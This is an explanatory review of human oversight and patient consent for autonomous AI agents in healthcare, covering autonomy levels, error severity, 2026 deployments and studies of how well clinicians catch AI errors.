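# Human oversight and patient consent for autonomous AI agents in healthcare

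## AI agents in clinical care and the levels of autonomy they are given

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, for example by sending a message or placing an order. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In healthcare, they first took on office work, including answering phones, booking visits, writing notes and processing insurance requests. Some now work closer to treatment, taking histories, messaging patients, preparing orders and, in a few places, renewing prescriptions.

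Older medical software gave clinicians information and left them to act on it. An AI agent can act on its own, sometimes before any clinician has looked at the case. Hospitals and lawmakers use two safeguards, human oversight and patient consent. Oversight means that people can still check and change what the system does. How much oversight and consent an agent needs depends on what it is allowed to do alone.

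### From advice to action

Clinical decision support is software that informs or advises a clinician, who then decides and acts. For example, a patient's supply of lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet, is about to run out, and the pharmacy sends the clinic a renewal request. When the doctor opens the request, the software warns that the patient's last potassium test was fourteen months ago and that lisinopril can raise potassium. The doctor may order a test, renew for one month in the meantime, or ignore the warning, but in every case the doctor makes the decision and signs it.

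An agent with the goal of handling renewal requests goes further. It opens the record, finds the old potassium result and books a blood test. When a normal result comes back, it messages the patient to ask about side effects and new medicines. If the patient mentions a potassium supplement, the agent stops and hands the case to a clinician, which is called escalation. If the patient reports nothing new, the agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy. This is a delegated action because the agent carries it out without a clinician approving that case beforehand.

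El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, turned this difference into a test. A system passes if it takes more than one action towards a goal, if it adjusts its next action based on what it learns, and if it uses outside tools, changes something in its surroundings or hands work over as the situation requires. The renewal agent passes, but a chatbot that only words its answers differently for each patient does not.

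An AI system can be called an agent without having the authority to change a patient's treatment. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe an agent whose goal is to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It retrieves guidelines, assesses bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions, and then recommends a monitoring programme. The agent does this work independently but does not change the treatment, and Dinc and Ardic reserve high-impact decisions for explicit clinical approval. Clinicians seem to care more about handing over work than about whether a system is called an agent. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, physicians and nurses distinguished, without prompting, between consulting a tool and delegating part of a workflow to it. One nurse welcomed the relief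 from organisational work but still wanted to know what the system had done.

A licensed professional must normally perform or authorise clinical acts. Doctors can prescribe, and in many places nurse practitioners, physician assistants and dentists can too, within limits set by local law. Pharmacists check and dispense prescriptions, and many jurisdictions let them extend or adjust certain prescriptions themselves. Nurses may act under a protocol. For example, a doctor signs a standing order specifying who may have a flu vaccine, and nurses vaccinate anyone who meets the criteria without asking the doctor each time. The protocol is the nearest ordinary precedent for an agent that acts alone, because no doctor approves the particular case. But under a protocol, a trained and licensed nurse is with the patient and can notice if something is wrong.

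El Arab and colleagues use the term "task allocation" to AI rather than "delegation", because "delegation" already has a professional and regulatory meaning in nursing. Their caution is sensible, since an agent that sends a renewal has not acquired a licence or taken over anyone's responsibility. "Delegated action" means only that no one approves the agent's action.

Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary authorisation, given after disclosure and with understanding. It is separate from a prescriber's authority to order a drug, since the patient may refuse a properly ordered drug.

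### Five levels and two boundaries

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, divides the range between a doctor doing everything and an agent doing everything into five levels. The lisinopril renewal illustrates each level below.

| Level | Name | What happens to the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the drug list and the last potassium result. |
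| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system recommends renewing, or testing potassium first. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The system prepares the order; a clinician must authorise this renewal before it goes out. |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system sends the renewal itself for listed drugs and stable patients, and escalates the rest. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The system manages the patient's blood pressure over months, changing dose or drug as readings arrive. |

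Two boundaries on this scale matter more than the others. One is between A1 and A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. An A1 system produces something to read, while an A2 system produces something that takes effect once a person releases it. Liu and Liu require that release to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If an order goes out because nobody objected within an hour, no one has explicitly authorised it. A doctor who signs without seeing the potassium result has not given informed authorisation, and a single signature for forty renewals is not specific to any of them.

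It matters who prepares an order, even if a person makes the final decision. At A1, the doctor has to write the order, and so has to look at the drug, dose and quantity. At A2, the agent has already written it, so the doctor can approve it in a moment but has to start again if they disagree.

The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3, where the system begins to act without anyone authorising each case at the time. At A3, people set the rules for which drugs and patients the agent handles and when it must stop. For example, a clinic could let an agent renew lisinopril for every patient with a normal potassium result, without anyone at the clinic opening those patients' records that day. At A4, the system also acts without case-by-case approval, and it can adapt the care as it goes.

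Liu and Liu classify each pair of task and action within a particular workflow, rather than whole products, because one product can act at several levels. The renewal agent, for example, books blood tests, questions patients, renews some prescriptions and passes others to a doctor. Calling it "an A3 system" would overstate its authority over the difficult cases, and calling it "an A2 system" would understate its authority over the easy ones. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose such a split by design, with one algorithm acting alone on a defined subset of cases and only supporting the clinician on the rest.

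A product's autonomy can also depend on its settings. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an April 2026 handbook chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, AI tools for the clinical inbox draft replies to patients and "in some configurations" send them. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same product and use it on opposite sides of the delegation boundary. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, on robots in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide differences in what the machine senses, what it recommends, how much it does unattended and who may override it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise rates each function separately.

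Liu and Liu want institutions to justify the level of autonomy they give a system, and they propose two documents. An "automation scope of practice", modelled on the list of things a professional may do, records the system's permissions and the conditions under which they hold. An "autonomy safety case" links these permissions to evidence from the actual deployment and to the remaining risks. When the supporting conditions fail, the institution withholds the action, moves it down a level or suspends it. For example, if the laboratory feed breaks, the renewal agent should drop from A3 to A2 or stop.

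Liu and Liu also do not assume that every system should move up the scale. A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task indefinitely. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, defends a design at roughly the A2 level, in which an agent prepares low-risk, protocol-based packages of work for a clinician to review, with deliberate friction at the high-risk steps. This design makes better use of the clinician's attention without requiring the agent to act alone.

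### Hard cases

The scale is a conceptual proposal, and Liu and Liu write that independent researchers still have to test, among other things, whether classifiers agree with one another. Three cases show where classifiers might disagree.

When an agent drafts an order and a doctor approves it with one click, the task is nominally at level A2. One click can be a perfectly good authorisation if the doctor has just examined the patient and read the draft. But if the screen shows only "Renew lisinopril? Approve" and the doctor has thirty more to get through before lunch, the authorisation is explicit and arguably case-specific, but hardly informed. The task then seems to have crossed the delegation boundary in practice. This is worse than openly moving it to A3, because nobody has written the rules and stopping conditions that A3 requires. El Arab and colleagues make a similar argument about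 nursing, where having a professional at the end of a workflow does not by itself show that review was informed, timely or sufficient.

If a task's level depends on how carefully the doctor reads, it can change during the week, and a purchasing committee cannot look it up. A workable compromise is to classify the task by whether the workflow allows careful reading. If the screen shows the relevant facts and the schedule leaves time to read them, the task is A2. Otherwise, the institution should govern it as A3.

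Some agents telephone patients each evening to remind them to take their tablets. Nobody approves each call, so it is technically already a delegated action, though it only repeats what a prescriber has ordered. If a patient complains of forgetting the evening dose, and the agent suggests taking it at breakfast and moves the reminder, the agent has given a new instruction that no clinician has confirmed. That makes the action A3, which is easy to miss because it happens in a "reminder call". The change makes no difference for atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug that patients can take at any time of day. But people with Parkinson's disease take levodopa at set hours to keep moving, and a shifted dose can leave someone barely able to walk for part of the day.

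Telling a patient what to do is better understood as an action, even if nothing in the record changes. A defender of the product might classify the agent as A1 because it only gave advice. But A1 advice goes to a clinician, who can discard it, whereas no clinician checks this advice before it reaches the patient, who may well act on it within a minute.

The hardest task to classify is deciding which patients a doctor sees first. The agent only produces a ranked list, which looks like advice. If the doctor reads the whole list and reorders it freely, the task is A1. If the booking system automatically fills appointment slots from the ranking, the agent has executed an action and the task is A3. Most clinics would fall in between, with doctors free to reorder the list but working from the top down. A patient ranked thirtieth with early signs of a heart attack would then wait because of the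 agent's ranking, although the agent never proposed an action for anyone to approve.

Liu and Liu record "decision influence" as a feature of each configuration, but they set the level by execution authority and case-specific authorisation, so a ranking that strongly influences decisions can still be rated A1. This is a limitation of the scale, which tracks actions well but delays and omissions poorly.

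### Reversibility and severity

The levodopa and atorvastatin calls have the same level of autonomy but very different stakes. The level is defined by who approves an act, so how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it need to be considered separately.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades the severity of errors in four tiers. At R0, an error causes administrative trouble. At R1, it misinforms a patient. At R2, it may influence diagnosis, triage or treatment, even if a clinician signs off. At R3, it may cause immediate harm through a direct intervention or a time-sensitive step. An agent's severity tier can differ widely from its autonomy level. An agent that books routine appointments unaided is at A3 and R0, while one that ranks patients in an emergency department may be only A1 but R2 or even R3. Setting oversight by autonomy level alone would therefore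 place stricter controls on the booking agent than on the emergency ranking.

In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a companion article on AI that controls physical devices, Liu and Liu (2026) divide "recoverability" into four parts: detectability, interruptibility, reversibility (or at least the possibility of clinical compensation) and limits on the consequences. The article was written with surgical assistance and patient-lifting machines in mind, but the list also applies to prescriptions. Suppose an agent renews lisinopril for a patient whose potassium is rising. The pharmacist may notice, the clinic can cancel the order before the patient collects it, and after that the patient can stop taking the tablets. A thirty-day supply also limits the harm more than a year's supply would. Now suppose the agent wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner. If nobody else sees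 the message and the patient obeys that evening, the result could be a stroke, which a corrected message cannot reverse.

Liu and Liu conclude that physical systems must be competent, but that the recoverability of their credible failures should limit how much authority they get. An agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time might therefore still have to stay at A2 for irreversible acts. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, applies much the same idea to orders. It treats drafting an order set for approval and placing an order as different degrees of agency, and holds that human oversight is most useful before an irreversible or high-consequence act and least useful as a nominal last step.

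*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* goes some way towards combining autonomy and stakes in a single number. Its four tiers combine clinical risk, ease of verification, time pressure and dependence on a physician's judgment, and severe or irreversible harm can trigger a higher level of review. A single tier is convenient for the manager who must assign reviewers, but it blurs who authorised what, which a patient or a court will ask after something goes wrong. Recording the A-level separately from the stakes seems worth the extra column.

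### What health systems use in late 2026

AI agents have gained autonomy fastest in telephone work. On November 17, 2026, Amazon Web Services announced that its Amazon Connect Health agents could manage incoming patient calls independently, as Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*. A caller can book a visit, request a prescription refill and ask about parking in one conversation, at any hour. The company says that the agents give no clinical advice and transfer urgent calls, frustrated callers and anyone who asks for a person. At UC San Diego Health, by Amazon's figures, the system cut about one minute from the average four-minute call, which freed roughly 630 staff hours a week, and reduced abandoned calls by 30 percent. These figures do not measure how often the agents failed to recognise an urgent call, which is the clinical risk.

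In a use closer to clinical work, Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). In a pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. The ranking problem also applies here, among patients for whom a fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency. The fall in direct calls is good news if the agent passes on the right calls quickly, but the routing figure alone doesn't show whether it does.

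*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a tool from Epic, a large supplier of medical record systems, that can query clinical data and pre-fill order sets. This is A2 if a clinician must then release the orders. The same chapter describes agents that, without a person triggering them, submit requests for prior authorisation, in which insurers approve care before paying for it. Adoption is uneven. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London was only launching a programme to investigate how agents could enter its workflows safely when ICT&health published *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) in late November.

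Research evidence lags behind these deployments. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) catalogued 29 agents and graded the evidence for each from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a randomised or quasi-experimental study showing outcomes that matter to patients). Twenty were at E0. The other nine were at E1, which covers early observation, simulation and bench tests, and several of those rested on press releases or company claims. None had reached E2, a prospective study of effects on clinical work. The search ended in October 2025. It included only agents that worked with a human in the loop, so it could not show how many worked without one.

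El Arab and colleagues searched as late as September 10, 2026, and found 28 reports connected to nursing. Thirteen passed their three-part test for agentic behaviour, four were unclear and eleven failed. Only two of the thirteen studied nurses working with a live system. In the patient-facing clinical workflows, professionals kept the authority to decide, and no report evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, likewise found that only 12 of their 58 sources from the ethics literature up to June 2025 dealt with agents in the strict sense. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, writes that many claims about research agents in biomedicine still rest on preprints, narrow benchmarks and simulated settings.

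*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), an interview study, is the most detailed source on how AI agents are used in practice, as opposed to how publications describe them. The researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025, including developers, people who install AI in health systems, and clinicians who use it. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes without starting from a fixed hypothesis.

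The participants disagreed about what "agentic" meant. Developers spoke of planning, memory and tool use, while those nearer the clinic tended to mean automating a workflow with concrete steps. They agreed almost completely that current systems have little autonomy. One called them "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that would make a clinical judgment by itself. The agents that worked were scribes, billing and scheduling tools, and aids such as an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators. That assistant cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still had to review the settings. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues summarise the field as "tightly bounded assistance". The participants attributed these limits partly to unreliable output and partly to liability, because a surgeon who remains "on the hook" has little reason to hand over control.

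Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. Their twenty interviews cannot establish this, especially since most participants came from academic centres, technology companies and research institutions, and the researchers observed no clinics directly. The claim is also too strong if taken literally, because in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the image. However, IDx-DR performs one fixed task and is not a multi-step agent. The study is credible as a report of what well-placed people saw around them in late 2025.

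The paper warns that practice may have changed since the interviews, and in some areas it has, most clearly in prescribing. One participant doubted that anyone would ever want agents to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine. Renewing an existing prescription is a much smaller step, but Utah has let an AI system do it, and the state's draft legislation of November 24, 2026 has a class for systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review", as Nonalgorithmic reported in *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The claim that even administrative agents are tightly constrained is also out of date, since such agents now complete whole telephone calls and some inbox tools send their own replies.

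The finding that humans retain authority over clinical AI agents has held up better. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, from June 2026, still describes current deployments as "substantially human-supervised", and the nursing review found the same in studies published up to September. But published studies are a poor guide to how common delegated action has become, because a hospital can switch an inbox tool from drafting to sending in an afternoon and doesn't have to publish anything about the change.

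## How well clinicians catch an AI system's errors

Having a clinician approve an agent's orders makes patients safer than full delegation only if the clinician notices the wrong ones. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to "AI reviewer". Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this, usually by showing them AI output that contains known errors and counting how many they miss.

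Much of clinicians' difficulty in catching an AI system's errors comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Clinicians can also overrule an output that was right, so review improves care only if it removes more errors than it adds.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians changed their answers after seeing a language model's. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the response of CORA, a language-model tool that searches and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could revise their answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers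 and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. The result is still worrying, because a physician who reads the source and finds apparent support has done roughly what a careful reviewer should do.

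By the paper's counts, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so the physicians did better with CORA than without it but worse than CORA by itself. They gave the right answer in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 where CORA was right, mostly because they kept their original answer after seeing CORA's. This does not settle who should decide in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient and ask questions.

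*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Blinded assessors scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice and 73.3 percent in the group with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent in the group with flawed advice.

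The scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors, and only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than 14 points. But no group worked without AI, so some of the difference may be help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of this literature, points out that the trial had no untrained group either. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but not whether the training helped.

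Clinical experience seems to offer some protection against an AI system's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* by Xu and colleagues. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more than experienced doctors did. But the physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, as clinicians nearly always do when they review an order an agent has prepared.

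### Doctors who review a draft

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to the daily work of supervising an inbox agent. In their simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90 percent of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy and 75 percent found them safe to use. The study cannot show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves.

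A pilot in live care at NYU Langone Health in New York gave a similar result. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reported that an AI tool drafted summaries of the hospital stay for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, even though the senior doctors who then reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

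*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots of AI-drafted replies, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor who shortens a reply and softens its tone may not have checked any dose it mentions. Doctors may also edit less as the drafts get better.

The number of errors a reviewer must catch depends heavily on the standard used to count them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They collected 565 notes from the same 142 consultations and had two AI models try to refute each suspected error. Of 5,898 suspected errors that seemed important enough to examine, 618 survived. Between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained a verified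 failure, depending on the standard. Even at the lower figure, a doctor who signs twenty notes a day would have five or six faulty ones to catch.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Judgements tend to stay close to their starting point, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and a reviewer starts from the draft. A doctor who writes a lisinopril renewal from scratch may think of potassium, but is less likely to do so when approving a draft that leaves it out.

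Omissions are especially hard to catch because a reviewer can check every line of a plan, find nothing wrong, and still miss a test that should have been included. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases modelled on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors.

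Radiologists had the same problems before language models arrived. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez recounts, 27 radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced. In another study, ten British readers detected a median of 71 percent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 percent of the same cancers when they used an AI system that failed to mark them. They seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance.

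Errors are harder still to catch when they are rare. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a clinician who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row will check the next one less carefully than the first. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 renewals, ten of them wrong. If doctors miss two-thirds of the errors, as in Biro's simulation, they catch three or four and let six or seven through. At thirty seconds per renewal, the review takes more than eight hours. The miss rate could well be higher in practice, because nearly a quarter of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, which gave the doctors more reason to stay alert.

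Time pressure adds to the problem but doesn't explain all of it. Qazi's participants had over twelve minutes per case, far more than clinicians typically spend on a refill request, and wrong advice still misled them.

Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after too many false ones. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, summarised by Sánchez, found that only 12 percent of the model's alerts were correct and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The evaluation did not measure how staff reacted, but they may have learned to dismiss the alerts. Reviewers could develop the same habit if an AI agent escalates too many harmless cases.

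### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the task themselves, but they may lose that ability if a machine does it for them, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and 19 experienced endoscopists still did some procedures without it. As Sánchez reports, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of unassisted procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter to patients, but a change in the mix of patients could explain some of it, because the study compared two periods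 rather than randomised groups.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a prospective Norwegian trial. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using similar software, while using it, and after they stopped. The trial measured the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

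| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The Polish situation is more relevant to human oversight, because reviewers work with an agent every day and have to manage without it only when it fails. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, one only 14, and the group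 had gained an average of about seventeen months of practice since the first phase. Neither study shows whether doctors who mostly approve prepared prescriptions become worse at writing their own.

### When doctors and AI do better together

Having a clinician check an AI system's work helps only when the two make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats this as the central condition for safe oversight, and cites experiments with online crowd workers in which people and AI together did better than either alone, but only under specific conditions. If a doctor and an agent both tend to overlook the same drug interaction, the doctor's review adds little protection against it.

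Wu and colleagues found that doctors and AI make different mistakes, but that doctors fail to take advantage of this. In their randomised crossover study, 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, some with conventional resources only and some with access to GPT-5.4. The plans were better with AI, but still worse than those of leading models alone. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the physician then left out. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than those of either the physicians or the model. The main failure in this study was that physicians neglected good advice, and a campaign to make doctors more suspicious of AI could make that worse.

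Other trials of diagnosis and treatment planning have also failed to show that clinicians working with AI outperform the AI alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians had a median score of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared workflows in which the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both workflows did better than conventional resources, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the collaboration did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

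The best results come from reading images. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it shows only that the combination beat human readers. In a randomised crossover trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) recorded 120 wrong AI predictions in 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings in which a pathologist erred by adopting one.

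Sánchez suggests that the contrast arises because a doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation.

### From test cases to working agents

Most of this research is about AI that gives advice, and very little is about agents that act. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models have used static written cases. Participants know they are being watched, which should make them more careful than usual. Planted errors are also far more common than errors in a good product. But no real patient depends on the answer, which may make participants less careful, and they can't draw on years of knowing the patient. The miss rates in these studies are therefore better evidence that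 a problem exists than of its size in a particular clinic.

A trial in real consultations found no sign that physicians copied the AI chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did little better than chance. The analysis did not test what physicians would have done with a wrong assessment from the chatbot.

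Reviewing an agent also differs from reviewing advice because the agent keeps working after the reviewer objects. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined corrections to clinical AI systems partway through a task. In its hospital cases, a bare rejection resolved the original error by the next checkpoint 26 percent of the time, barely more than the 24 percent with no intervention. A structured correction resolved it 74 percent of the time, but new potential harm followed 28 percent of structured corrections, compared with 19 percent of bare rejections. An "approve or reject" button may therefore be a poor tool for supervising an agent, and someone needs to check the agent's work again after a correction.

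### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial designed much like Qazi's. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

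That is a useful gain, though the interval is wide and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light is also an AI output, so if the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong recommendation. Chanda's results on citations suggest that many doctors would then follow it.

In Xu's study, physicians deferred more to the AI when its answer came first, which supports asking clinicians to form a judgement before they see that answer. This is only a partial remedy, because Chanda's physicians all committed to an answer first and still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. A doctor who must decide on each renewal before opening the agent's draft also saves little time by having an agent. A clinic could reserve the method for high-risk orders and a random sample of the rest.

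Explanations help clinicians catch AI errors less than their popularity suggests. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Telling people to think harder is not enough either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people stop and consider alternatives, failed to reduce diagnostic error among medical students.

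Automated checks can remove some errors before a person sees them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested fixed rules and a language-model checker on agents that write to radiology records. Each lowered the rate of high-severity errors by about three percentage points, and together they removed about a third of the errors that remained with access permissions alone.

### Remedies that remain proposals

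Managers could plant known errors among an agent's drafts, measure what share the reviewers notice, and remove the rest before they reach patients. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans. The method would also keep reviewers alert, but no published trial appears to have tested it on clinicians who review AI drafts. It would add work, and a planted error that reached a patient would be a serious incident.

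*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends setting an expected review time and tracking how often clinicians override the agent. It treats an override rate near zero as a possible sign of rubber-stamping. But a very accurate agent would produce the same rate, so the rate is hard to interpret unless someone also independently checks a sample of the approved cases.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* proposes that people review only the statements that automated checks cannot verify. This would demand less of reviewers' attention, but it would leave them with the hardest errors. A larger checker did not reduce the remaining errors, which suggested to the researchers that these errors consist of misleading content that looks well supported. The physicians in Chanda's study resisted that kind of error only about a third of the time. Reviewers who check only the unverified statements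 would probably also need information that the agent did not select, such as the full record or a call to the patient.

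## Oversight when an agent acts faster than people can review

In a hypothetical large health system, an agent performs 10,000 actions a day, including prescription renewals, test bookings and replies to patients. If a clinician needs two minutes to review each action, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours, or a full day's work for about 42 clinicians on eight-hour shifts. At thirty seconds per action, ten or eleven clinicians could review them all. But each would have to judge more than 900 actions per shift, and automation bias would probably lead them to miss many of the bad ones.

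A system acts at machine speed when it takes too many actions, or acts too quickly, for people to review each action before it takes effect. The hypothetical agent takes too many actions, while an insulin pump acts too quickly, changing the dose every few minutes even while the patient and the doctor are asleep.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. A health system that hired 42 clinicians to approve the agent's actions would have little reason to use the agent. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can intervene, but does not approve each action. This is meaningful oversight only if that person has the knowledge, time, authority and practical means to change what the system does. A manager who gets a monthly dashboard and cannot switch the agent off lacks the authority and the practical means.

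### Alternatives to approving each act

Some forms of oversight stop an error before it reaches a patient, while others only reveal it afterwards.

| Form of oversight | What it can prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Acts outside the permitted drugs, doses or patients | Wrong acts within the limits |
| Hard stop with escalation | Acts in cases with a listed warning sign | Cases where the agent misses the sign |
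| Delay before an act takes effect | Errors that someone notices during the delay | Errors that nobody looks for in time |
| Live monitoring | Errors that a watcher recognises and can stop | Acts that finish before the watcher reacts |
| Retrospective review | Repeats of an error, and harm that is still reversible | The first error, which review can only discover |
| Automatic suspension | Further errors after the trigger | Errors before the trigger, or errors that never set it off |

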